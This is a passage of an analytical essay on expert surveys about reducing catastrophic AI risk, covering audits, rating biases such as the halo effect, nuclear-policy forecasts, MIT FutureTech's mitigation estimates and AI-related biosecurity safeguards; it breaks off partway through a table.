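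The researchers did not ask whether thresholds were a sensible tool, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that they were. Some participants questioned the whole approach in the comments. Experts also showed little support for automatic rules tied to estimates of risk. They agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk were lacking (mean score 1.23), and their mean score was zero on whether this was a reason to avoid strict rules, such as banning the release of any system whose estimated risk is too high. The same doubt applies to Abaluck's proposal for pauses triggered by forecasts.

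### Which laws and policies look promising

The least optimistic answers come from the United States. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study conducted for the American research institute RAND. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The aim was to find ways to give developers an incentive to reduce the risk of catastrophes, including cyberattacks, attacks with biological weapons and loss of human control over AI.

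The panel was uncertain whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible. It considered incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the two most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors the least. By the last round, the experts had become more sceptical that most of the categories were feasible, and they thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

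Romanosky and colleagues infer that decision-makers may do better to focus on promising steps that don't need the federal government, such as well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems.

The date may have affected the panel's mood. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order, which had imposed requirements on companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. RAND published the results in March 2026, but they reflect a small group's views of American politics more than a year earlier.

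### Why audits rank high in some studies and low in another

The three studies asked different questions about audits, so an expert could answer each differently without changing their mind. The 2023 survey asked whether companies should commission audits, and a respondent could say yes while opposing any law on the subject. Uuk and colleagues asked whether audits would be effective if the law required them and everyone did their job. RAND's panel was asked whether making audits compulsory was desirable and feasible, so it had to consider the political obstacles that Uuk and colleagues had told their respondents to ignore.

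An expert's ranking of two measures can reverse once the chance of adoption is counted. In an invented example, an expert believes that mandatory audits, properly enforced, would remove 30% of the risk of catastrophe but have only a 5% chance of becoming law. The same expert believes that a programme rewarding people who disclose dangerous flaws would remove 4% of the risk and has a 60% chance of adoption. Asked which measure would be more effective if it were in force, the expert chooses audits. With the chance of adoption included, the expected reduction in risk is 1.5% for audits and 2.4% for the disclosure programme.

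RAND's panel ranked voluntary safety standards near the top and mandatory ones near the bottom. If full compliance were guaranteed, a mandatory standard should reduce risk at least as much as a voluntary one with the same content, because it would also bind companies that would ignore the voluntary one. So the experts were probably reacting to the compulsion itself. They may have doubted that Congress would act or that an agency could enforce the rules, or they may have thought mandates would cost too much or write immature tests into law.

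Respondents to the thresholds survey favored features close to those of a mandatory audit, so it would be too simple to conclude that experts prefer voluntary measures. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify (1.56, the highest score) and that governments could enforce (1.46), with accredited third parties checking whether systems had exceeded them (1.28). But they were describing what good thresholds would look like, and didn't have to judge whether any government would introduce them.

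The respondents differed too. RAND's 24 experts all worked in the United States. Of the participants in the thresholds survey who gave a location, only 31% lived there, and the EU had passed a law with a compute threshold by the time they answered. Half of the 2023 respondents worked for AI companies. In a group of 24, a few people with strong views on regulation can change which categories come first. The Delphi format may also have mattered, since participants who see one another's reasons can learn of obstacles they would have missed in an 11-minute questionnaire.

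These studies differed in question, panel, country, date and format, so nobody can tell from them how much each difference contributed to the differing results. A researcher could test the effect of the question by randomly assigning half of one panel to assume good enforcement and the other half to allow for the enforcement they expect. If audits ranked high in one half and low in the other, the assumption would be the cause. Without such a test, differences in the question seem the most likely main explanation, because RAND's panel was explicitly judging feasibility and grew more doubtful about it as the study went on.

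### What agreement cannot show about the size of an effect

Expert agreement is most informative about whether a measure would raise or lower risk. Most of Uuk and colleagues' respondents agreed that audits would be effective, meaning that audits would lower the risks in question. The 2023 answers are less direct, but if many of those experts had feared that audits would backfire, presumably more than 2% would have withheld their agreement.

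The measure that more experts endorse can have the smaller expected effect. Suppose that 100 experts put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and all of them believe audits would reduce it to 9.9%. Suppose also that 60 of them believe an international treaty would reduce it to 5%, while the other 40 think the treaty would have no effect. In a survey, 100% of the experts would agree that audits reduce the risk and 60% would agree that the treaty does, but the average expected reduction would be 0.1 percentage points for audits and 3 points for the treaty.

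A mean score on a five-point scale does not solve this problem, because how strongly experts agree with a measure can depend on other things, such as its cost. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, scored 1.5 in the 2023 survey. An expert might strongly support them because they are cheap, while expecting them to remove 1% of the risk. The same expert might think that a long worldwide pause would remove half the risk and still oppose it as too costly.

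The effect of requiring a practice also depends on what companies already do. External red teaming, in which companies hire outsiders to try to make a model misbehave, was another of the most popular practices in 2023. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues noted that it was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Requiring a company to do what it does anyway would barely change the risk from that company, even if red teaming prevented a great deal of harm. Most of the benefit would come from getting other companies to adopt the practice or stopping companies from abandoning it, and the survey did not ask about either.

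Separate ratings also don't show how measures overlap. Risk assessments, capability tests, red teaming and audits may all catch the same dangerous model. An expert could strongly support all four, yet think that any one of them would add almost nothing once the other three were in place. A government therefore cannot add up 50 favourable ratings to work out how much safer the 50 measures together would make the world.

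The 2023 statements also did not specify a harm or a date, so respondents who agreed about audits may have had different dangers in mind. Uuk and colleagues named the risks, but some, such as discrimination, need not involve a catastrophe.

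## Do experts tell one measure from another?

Experts who approve of 27 measures may have weighed each one and found it useful, or they may simply approve of regulating AI. Most surveys of AI measures have not published enough data to show which. When researchers made experts choose between measures, the experts picked favourites, but often different ones. In a study of nuclear risk, the median expert expected one policy to cut the risk of catastrophe by 25% and another by 9%, which is the clearest sign that specialists can distinguish policies by their effects.

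### How ratings become flat

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike examined the ratings that army officers gave their subordinates for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. He found the correlations between these ratings "too high and too even". For three of the raters, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike concluded that officers thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior, and that this feeling influenced every score. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

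An expert on AI could do the same with policies, giving audits, licensing and compute reporting 4 out of 5 each because all three are forms of regulation. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) describes a strong and a weak version of the effect. In the strong version, a general impression changes a rater's judgement of an item even when the rater knows enough to judge it on its own. In the weak version, raters rely on the impression only where the information is vague. The weak version seems more likely with AI policies, because surveys describe each measure in a sentence or two and there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

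Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content. Some people are agreeable by temperament or defer to what they think the researcher believes. Others look for a reason why a statement might be true and stop when they find one. If all 27 statements in a survey describe a measure as effective, this habit raises every rating. Researchers can check for it by reversing some statements. An expert who agrees both that audits would reduce the risk and that they would make little difference is probably agreeing out of habit.

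Straight-lining means giving the same answer to every question in a set. It can be a sign of satisficing, which means putting in just enough effort to produce an acceptable answer. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, presents satisficing as an explanation for several answering habits that had long puzzled researchers. Long questionnaires make satisficing tempting. Uuk and colleagues asked each expert for 108 ratings, one for each of 27 measures on each of four risks, and also invited written reasons. Another 29 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and the researchers excluded their answers.

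### A test for flat ratings

Researchers can test whether experts tell one measure from another by splitting the variation in the ratings into three parts. The first is differences between respondents, some of whom give higher scores than others to every measure. The second is differences between measures, some of which get higher scores than others from everyone. The third is the variation that the first two don't explain.

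In this invented example, three experts score three measures from 1 ("strongly disagree that it would work") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Respondent | Audits | Licensing | Compute reporting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 |
| Average | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 |

The panel rated the measures equally on average, at 4.33 each. A summary could still accurately report 89% agreement that the measures would work, because eight of the nine scores are 4 or 5.

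The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each of the nine scores and the overall average of 4.33, which is 4. The respondents' part is calculated from their averages. Ana's is 0.67 above the overall average, Ben's is equal to it and Chloe's is 0.67 below. The squares of these distances add up to 0.89, and multiplying by three, because each person gave three scores, gives 2.67. The measures' part is zero because their averages are identical. That leaves a remainder of 1.33. Respondents account for 67% of the variation, measures for none and the remainder for 33%.

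Now suppose Ana had given 5, 5 and 3, and Ben and Chloe had each given 5, 4 and 4. These are the same nine scores in a different arrangement, and agreement is still 89%. But audits now average 5, licensing 4.33 and compute reporting 3.67, while the three respondents have the same average. Differences between measures account for 67% of the variation in scores, and differences between respondents account for none.

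A large remainder can come from real disagreement about which measure is best or from careless answers. If three experts each gave 5 to a different measure and 3 to the other two, all the variation would be in the remainder, because each expert would have a clear favourite but the panel as a whole would not. Asking the same experts the same questions again a few weeks later would help distinguish the two, because real preferences should mostly persist.

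Saal and colleagues found that psychologists used several other checks, such as how much one rater's scores vary from item to item and how strongly scores on different items correlate. All of these checks require each respondent's individual answers, not just percentages of agreement.

### What the published AI results show

No survey of AI measures appears to have published a breakdown of this kind, but the results from Uuk and colleagues contain some evidence against pure straight-lining. Depending on the risk, agreement that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would be effective ranged from 51% to 84%, while agreement for whistleblower protections ranged only from 66% to 75%. The ranges could not have differed in this way if every expert had given one answer all the way down the page.

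The researchers also asked each expert which combination of ten measures would be most effective. Someone choosing ten of the 27 at random would include any particular measure 37% of the time. Almost two-thirds of the 76 experts included independent audits before release, far more than chance would produce. The researchers recommended eight measures as priorities, partly because more than 40% of experts had chosen each of them. But a measure could pass 40% by chance, since if 76 people chose at random, the share choosing any given measure would usually fall between about 26% and 48%.

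Audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and risk assessments before release came near the top in both the separate ratings and the combinations. A ban on high-stakes applications did better in the combinations than in the separate ratings, while giving vetted outside researchers access to models did worse. An expert who had already chosen audits might think access for researchers would add little. But Uuk and colleagues caution that these differences may only reflect inconsistent answers to a complicated survey.

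The main survey also left out some of the weaker measures. In June 2024, before it began, 15 workshop participants rated 37 measures. The five lowest-rated were labels for AI-generated content, restrictions on deepfakes, approval of critical decisions by two people, restrictions on users with a history of misuse, and internal ethics reviews. The final list of 27 omits three of these and includes the other two only as parts of a broader measure on company governance. So the workshop participants did tell measures apart, and removing the ones they thought weak would make later ratings more alike even without a halo effect.

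### What happens when experts must choose

*Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026, Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*) is about disinformation rather than catastrophe, but it shows how much it matters whether experts rate or rank the options. Between July 2025 and March 2026, 54 specialists rated the effectiveness of five responses to AI-generated disinformation from 1 to 7, and also ranked them from most to least effective.

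The specialists rated all five responses favourably. Between 63% and 74% gave each one a score of 5 or more, and the averages ranged only from 4.57 for technical detection to 5.24 for government regulation. The published figures are enough for a rough version of the variance test. The scores for regulation had a standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, of 1.65. If the scores for the other responses were about as spread out, differences between the five responses account for about 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 1.5% if the answers were random.

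The ranking showed more disagreement. Government regulation received 30% of the "most effective" votes, the largest share, but also 15% of the "least effective" votes. Media literacy was split more evenly, with 26% and 24%. The average ranks of the five responses all fell between 2.98 and 3.28, close to the 3 that a panel with no agreement would produce. The data did not show the two camps that Loth and colleagues had expected, one favouring technical fixes and the other regulation.

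These rankings are weak evidence that specialists hold firm but conflicting views. A specialist who thought all five responses equally good still had to put one first and one last. If everyone had chosen at random, each response would have received about 11 of the 54 "most effective" votes, and regulation received about 16. Some people must also have repeated or skipped a rank, because complete rankings of five items average exactly 3 and the published range implies an average of at least 3.04.

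### Why similar ratings may be right

Experts may rate measures similarly because the measures really are similar in value. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), a review in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, argues that researchers had failed to separate real similarities from illusory ones. It recommends a moratorium on using halo scores as outcomes in applied research. Even in Thorndike's army ratings, some of the correlation between leadership and character could have been real.

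Straight-lining can be sincere too. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, give the example of a teenager who has never been bullied and so truthfully answers "never" to a series of questions about bullying. In a large American survey they examined, 16.4% of respondents gave the same answer to every question in a set about satisfaction with life. When they simulated attentive respondents, better questions produced more straight-lining under many common conditions, because the answers contained less random error. Excluding every straight-liner can therefore exclude careful respondents.

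Measures may also depend on one another. For example, auditing models does little unless someone can stop the release of those that fail, and that power does little without audits. Suppose either measure alone would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but both together would lower it by 10. An expert who imagines each measure alone will rate both as weak, while one who assumes the other measure is already in place will rate both as strong. Both experts would be right to rate the two measures equally. Participants in the 2024 workshop also thought that no single measure would be enough and that governments and companies would need a portfolio.

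Researchers could test for a halo by adding a measure that should do almost nothing, such as requiring AI companies to print a risk warning in their annual reports. If experts rated the warning nearly as high as audits, the likely reason would be general approval of regulation. A rating near the bottom would make it easier to take similar scores for the serious measures at face value. A similar check would help interpret the similar reductions that Saeri and colleagues' panel gave for 24 different risks.

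### Questions that separate measures

Ranking is the simplest way to make respondents distinguish between measures, but putting 27 measures in order is tedious and the middle of the list is likely to be arbitrary. Best-worst questions are easier because the respondent sees only a few measures at a time, perhaps four, and picks the most and least effective. Showing each of the 27 measures four times takes only 27 of these questions. Researchers can then score each measure by how often people picked it as best, minus how often they picked it as worst. Respondents who tend to agree with any statement can't do so in this format, and those who favour all regulation still have to choose between measures.

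Neither method shows how large an effect is, and agreement ratings don't either. Experts give more information when they divide 100 points between measures in proportion to their effects, since they can give one measure 60 points and another 2. If they are asked to divide money instead of points, their answers will also reflect cost and political feasibility.

A legislator would learn most from asking how much one more measure would change the risk of catastrophe, given those already in force. To answer, an expert estimates the risk under a stated set of policies, then again with one measure added. This accounts for overlap and dependence between measures, but the answer changes with the starting set, as it did for licensing with and without mandatory testing. A survey couldn't ask about every starting set, because 27 measures can be combined in about 134 million ways. It could instead ask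 for each measure's effect when added to current law and when removed from the full package. A large gap between the two answers would show that the measure overlaps with the others or depends on them.

### How nuclear experts separated six policies

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years, at some point before 2045. The median expert put it at 5%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The researchers then asked how each of six policies would change these estimates, and told participants to count only what the policy itself would cause. In all, 109 experts and 39 superforecasters completed this part of the study, although the estimates of effects in the table come from somewhat fewer.

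Participants also ranked the policies by how much they wanted to see each one implemented. Each person ranked nine policies: the six below and three about a particular rivalry, such as the one between India and Pakistan. If people ranked at random, a policy would be in the top three 33% of the time.

| Policy | Median cut in risk, experts | Median cut in risk, superforecasters | Experts who thought it would lower risk | Experts who ranked it in their top three |
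|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network between leaders | 25% | 15% | 89% | 58% |
| Reviews of how weapons might be used by accident | 20% | 10% | 78% | 50% |
| Joint rules on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 78% | 39% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 61% | 41% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 64% | 13% |
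| Treaty to stop making material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 58% | 28% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | 93% | – |

These respondents distinguished between the policies. Experts expected the communications network to reduce the risk almost three times as much as the treaty on weapons material, and 42% thought the treaty would make no difference. The superforecasters expected smaller effects but ranked the policies in nearly the same order, which would be unlikely if the differences were just noise.

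Experts still disagreed a lot about each policy. The middle half expected the communications network to cut the risk by between 10% and 51%. Some of this disagreement may come from general optimism or pessimism about policy, since experts with more years in the field tended to expect smaller effects from five of the six policies.

The study's format probably helped experts distinguish between the policies. Participants received a full description of each policy, with a date for its completion, and had to explain their forecasts in writing. The median expert spent about seven and a half hours on the study's two surveys, compared with 11 minutes for the 2023 survey on AI companies. Nuclear experts have also had decades to debate test bans and hotlines, so AI experts might still separate policies less clearly even if they spent as long on the surveys.

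The rankings show differences that the estimates of effects do not. Experts expected ratifying the test ban and ending the president's sole authority to cut the risk by the same 10%, but 41% ranked ratification in their top three and only 13% ranked ending sole authority there. Some opponents of ending sole authority thought it would weaken deterrence or slow the US response in a crisis. 8% of experts thought it would raise the risk, while none thought that of the other five policies.

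Williams and colleagues also asked participants to rank the policies by how much they would like $500 million to go to a non-profit working for each one. This time, participants had to consider the chance of adoption and the difference the money would make, as well as the policy's effect. The share of experts who ranked the AI rules in their top three rose from 39% to 52%, while the share for the test ban fell from 41% to 28%. The median expert put the chance of adoption without the money at 20% for the AI rules and 6.5% for the test ban.

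Experts seem to have allowed for overlap when they estimated the effect of all six policies together. Adding up their medians for the six policies gives a 94% cut in risk. If each policy removed its share of whatever risk the others left, the six would cut the risk by about 65%. The experts' median estimate for the package was lower still, at 50%. For superforecasters, the second calculation gives about 36%, but their median estimate was higher, at 42%, so they may have expected some of the policies to reinforce one another. These comparisons are rough because the median for each policy can come from a different person.

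## How much do expert panels think mitigation would cut the risk?

Saeri and colleagues' panel expected that a reasonable effort by governments and companies would cut the chance of catastrophe from each of the five most severe AI risks by roughly 40% to 60%. Nuclear experts expected a similar cut, 50%, from six policies together. But the nuclear experts had read a full description of each policy, while the AI experts had read only one sentence about efforts in general.

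### How the panel estimated harm

The panel rated 24 risks, from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Members needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial publications, and they chose which risks they knew enough about to rate. More people claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities (120) and in weapons and cyberattacks (84) than in environmental harm (34).

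For each risk, the researchers asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the five years to 2030. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels. The researchers defined each level for ten kinds of harm, and these are the definitions for three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
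| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy |

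MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible. A cyberattack that cost $200 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophic harm from $10 billion to $100 billion, which left no level for a loss of $50 billion.

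Some experts thought AI had already crossed the financial threshold, or could cross it in a future that was going well. One wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost far more than $20 billion a year, or over $100 billion in five years. Another pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's salary of $100,000 would count as a catastrophe on this scale even if society as a whole was flourishing. Mitigation can achieve little on such views, because new safeguards cannot prevent losses that have already happened. These experts were probably a minority, since the average probability given for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%. If more than half of those who rated that category had agreed with the first expert and answered near 100%, the average would have been about 50% or higher.

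### How far the probabilities fell

In the survey's "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

The table shows the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm for seven of the risks. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, and "misalignment" means AI acting against human goals or values. "Power centralisation" means AI concentrating wealth and power in the hands of a few.

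| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |
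| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 10 | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% | 6 | 45% |

Most of the probabilities come from the paper, but the baseline for environmental harm and the mitigated figure for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site. The shares are calculated from the other columns. Because the mitigated figures are whole percentages, the shares could be off by a few points, or about five for environmental harm. The intervals show how much the averages might have differed if the researchers had recruited a different group of similar experts. They don't show how likely the experts are to be right.

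Four risks in the table stayed above 10% with mitigation, as did inequality and unemployment, at 11%. All 24 risks stayed above 5%. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-management frameworks, such as those for dam safety, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They also caution that small changes to the severity definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

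Experts' comments may help explain why some risks stayed high. One wrote that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, so technical safeguards do little to stop power from concentrating. Another expected mitigation to target safety rather than competition between firms, and antitrust cases to move slowly.

The large fall for competitive dynamics is more surprising, since the researchers describe racing as a problem that individual companies have little incentive to solve. A company that slows down for safety bears the burden itself but shares the benefit with everyone. The fall may be so large because the mitigation scenario assumes away much of the problem. Racing is dangerous largely because companies and governments fail to take precautions together, and experts were told to imagine that they make an effort. The 58% cut may therefore reflect the value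 of cooperation more than how easily a government could bring it about.

The reductions in the different risks should not be added together, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says that the probabilities are not independent and should not be combined into one figure. The panel did not estimate the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, so the study can't show how much mitigation would reduce it.

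### What a fall in average severity means

The researchers also summarised all five levels in a single score, by numbering them from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and weighting each number by its probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which an expert assigns 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

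The panel expected mitigation to reduce every risk. Its average scores fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, with a median fall of 0.44, and all 24 falls were statistically significant.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret because the score counts every step on the scale equally. An expert could produce a fall of 0.44 by moving 44 percentage points of probability down one level, such as from substantial to minor harm, or by moving just 11 points down four levels, from catastrophic to negligible. The second change would matter far more to most people, because the step from minor to negligible might save a few thousand dollars, while the step from catastrophic to severe might save millions of lives. The probabilities of catastrophe are therefore a better guide to what mitigation might achieve against the worst outcomes.

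### Headroom or tractability

The risks with high baselines tended to have the largest estimated reductions in percentage points. Experts might think these risks are easier to reduce, but the reductions could also be larger because there is more risk to remove (a 9% risk, for example, cannot fall by 10 points).

In the panel's estimates, six of the 24 risks started below 10%, and all six stayed above 5% with mitigation, so none of them can have fallen by as much as 5 percentage points. A fall from 9% to 5% would be only 4 points, but it would cut the risk by 44%, the same share as for dangerous capabilities.

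Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate headroom from tractability. They add a third possibility, that mitigation may already be under way for the risks that fell most. This could explain the larger drops even though business as usual also includes existing measures, because experts may have found it easier to imagine extending measures they had already seen working.

Risks with higher baselines have more room to fall, and comparing proportional cuts gives some idea of how much this matters. Experts expected mitigation to cut four of the seven risks in the table by similar proportions, 43% to 47%. Among those four, the difference between a fall of 10 points and one of 6 comes almost entirely from their different baselines, so it isn't evidence that dangerous capabilities are easier to control than false information.

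The starting level of risk doesn't fully explain the size of the reductions, though. Estimates for competitive dynamics, misalignment and environmental harm all started at about 17%, but fell by 10, 8 and 5 percentage points respectively. Experts may well have thought that racing was easier to reduce than the environmental damage from data centres. But different people rated each risk and may have imagined stronger measures for some than for others, so the comparison doesn't reliably show which risks are easier to reduce.

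Similar cuts are hard to interpret too. The experts may have judged several risks to be about equally tractable, or they may have applied the same rule of thumb to each. A halo effect could also have made the ratings more alike. One expert noticed that mitigation had changed their own estimates for overreliance on AI by about 5 percentage points, and wondered how much bias came from moving an answer by a round number such as 5 or 10. A rule of thumb can make some risks look more tractable than others even if the expert never considered the measures. Taking 5 points off every risk makes small risks look the most tractable in relative terms, while halving every risk makes large ones look the most tractable in absolute terms.

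### What the experts imagined

Six pilot testers took the one-sentence mitigation scenario to mean realistic near-term measures. The panel's written comments show how much room it left.

For dangerous capabilities, one expert listed controls on computing power, mandatory tests before release and incident reporting. An expert on misalignment thought much of the reduction would come from slowing AI progress and forcing laboratories to adopt basic security. For cyberattacks, another thought the pragmatic answer was for both attackers and defenders to have capable AI. That expert still expected catastrophic losses, but with faster recovery. An expert on competitive dynamics imagined developers forming a jointly owned insurance company to police one another. Someone rating the loss of human agency had much lighter measures in mind, such as labelling the origin of content and giving users a choice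 of services.

A slowdown in AI progress and a labelling rule are very different policies, and some people would not call a slowdown pragmatic. One expert also objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear regulators do not cut back on safety to save money. The expert thought that substantial harm would remain if AI safeguards had to be cheap.

Saeri and colleagues say these differences add noise to comparisons between the two scenarios. They could also bias comparisons between risks. If people who rated misalignment tended to imagine a slowdown, and people who rated false information tended to imagine labels, the larger fall for misalignment would be partly due to the stronger policy. The study did not test individual policies, so the researchers propose a separate Delphi study on which mitigations would work and how tractable the risks are.

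### When points and proportions disagree

Absolute and relative reductions can rank the same two risks in opposite orders. In the panel's results, the risk from power centralisation fell by 7 points and the risk from false information by 6, but the relative reduction was larger for false information (45% compared with 39%). These differences are small and another panel might reverse them, though in principle they could be much larger. Lowering a risk from 2% to 0.5% removes 75% of it, compared with 25% for lowering a risk from 20% to 15%, but the second reduction prevents a catastrophe in 5 of every 100 possible futures and the first in only 1.5.

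Cost-benefit analysis needs the absolute figure because what a policy gains is the catastrophes it prevents. If p₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the policy, p₁ the probability with it and L the loss a catastrophe would cause, then:

expected benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × L

The relative reduction, r, can replace the difference only if the baseline is put back in, giving p₀ × r × L.

Suppose four people agree that a programme would cost $50 billion and would cut the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 44%, the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. They disagree only about how likely the catastrophe would be without the programme.

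| Risk without the programme | Risk with it | Fall in points | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 22 | $220 billion |
| 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | $95 billion |
| 5% | 2.8% | 2.2 | $22 billion |
| 0.5% | 0.28% | 0.22 | $2.2 billion |

The first two people should support the programme and the last two should oppose it, even though all four agree on how well it would work. More research on how well it works might not settle their argument, because they would still disagree about how much risk there is.

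Percentage-point falls in risk are comparable only if they concern the same outcome. In the 2022 forecasting tournament (XPT), the median AI expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.35%. If mitigation also cut that by 44%, the fall would be about 0.15 points, far smaller than the 9.5 points for dangerous capabilities. But a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a fall of 0.15 points would save 1.2 million lives on average, while a fall of 9.5 points in the chance of a catastrophe that killed one million would save 95,000.

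Relative reductions are useful to readers who reject the panel's baselines. Someone who thinks AI specialists exaggerate the danger, but trusts them on how much safeguards help, could apply the 44% reduction to their own baseline. That works only if mitigation removes the same share of a small risk as of a large one, which it might not. If the risk is small because companies would fix most problems anyway, a policy may remove a smaller share of what remains.

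### Why averages can mislead about proportions

Each share in the results table is one panel average divided by another, which can differ from the average of the reductions that each expert expected. Medians can mislead even more. In this invented example, three experts estimate a risk with and without a policy.

| | Without the policy | With the policy | Fall in points | Fall as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
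| First expert | 20% | 4% | 16 | 80% |
| Second expert | 10% | 9% | 1 | 10% |
| Third expert | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 4.5% | 1 | 10% |
| Mean | 11.7% | 5.8% | 5.8 | 33% |

Two of the three experts expect the policy to cut the risk by only 10%, so the median of the three individual cuts is also 10%. The median risk falls by 55%, from 10% without the policy to 4.5% with it, but no expert expects a cut of that size. The 55% comes from comparing the second expert's estimate without the policy to the third expert's estimate with it.

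This problem affects any reduction calculated from published medians, such as the 68% cut in epidemic risk from the study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues. The typical expert in that study may have expected a much larger or smaller cut.

Means work better for falls in percentage points. In the example, the mean falls from 11.7% to 5.8%, and the difference equals the average of the three individual falls. Saeri and colleagues report means, so the 10-point fall for dangerous capabilities is the average fall the experts expected, as long as the same people answered for both scenarios.

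Their means are less reliable as a guide to proportions. Dividing the means in the example gives a cut of 50%, but the average of the three individual cuts is 33%. The first figure is higher because experts with higher baselines count for more:

(20 × 80% + 10 × 10% + 5 × 10%) ÷ (20 + 10 + 5) = 50%

The first expert has four times the weight of the third because they are more worried. In the same way, the 44% cut for dangerous capabilities gives an expert who put the baseline at 60% thirty times the weight of one who put it at 2%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so this weighting could matter a good deal. The typical expert expected a cut smaller than 44% if the most worried experts expected the largest percentage cuts, and a cut larger than 44% if they expected the smallest.

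Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating each person's relative reduction first and then taking the median. But then an expert whose estimate falls from 0.2% to 0.1% counts as much as one whose estimate falls from 40% to 20%, and an expert who starts at zero has no relative reduction. If a study reported both the median relative reduction and the mean fall in percentage points, readers would learn how effective the typical expert thinks mitigation is and how much risk the panel as a whole expects it to remove.

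## Would closed weights and DNA screening offset AI's biological risk?

When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in biology and biosecurity, the median expert thought three safeguards together would offset most of the risk added by AI. Developers would keep the weights of frontier models (the most capable ones) private and protect those models against jailbreaks, and the law would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. This study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues comes much closer than Saeri and colleagues' survey to estimating the effects of particular policies. But its main estimate is for all three safeguards combined. Scientists were also still asking for a law requiring DNA orders to be screened in June 2026.

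### What the experts forecast

The 46 experts included faculty from top molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Most had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to TIME, the experts and the 22 superforecasters took the survey between December 2024 and February 2025.

Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, first without any special assumptions and then under 13 scenarios about what language models could do. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in virology experiments. The researchers also asked how safeguards would change the risk if AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus.

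These are the median expert's answers. The ten-year figures follow from the annual ones if the risk stays constant.

| Assumption | Annual risk in 2028 | Risk over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.0% |
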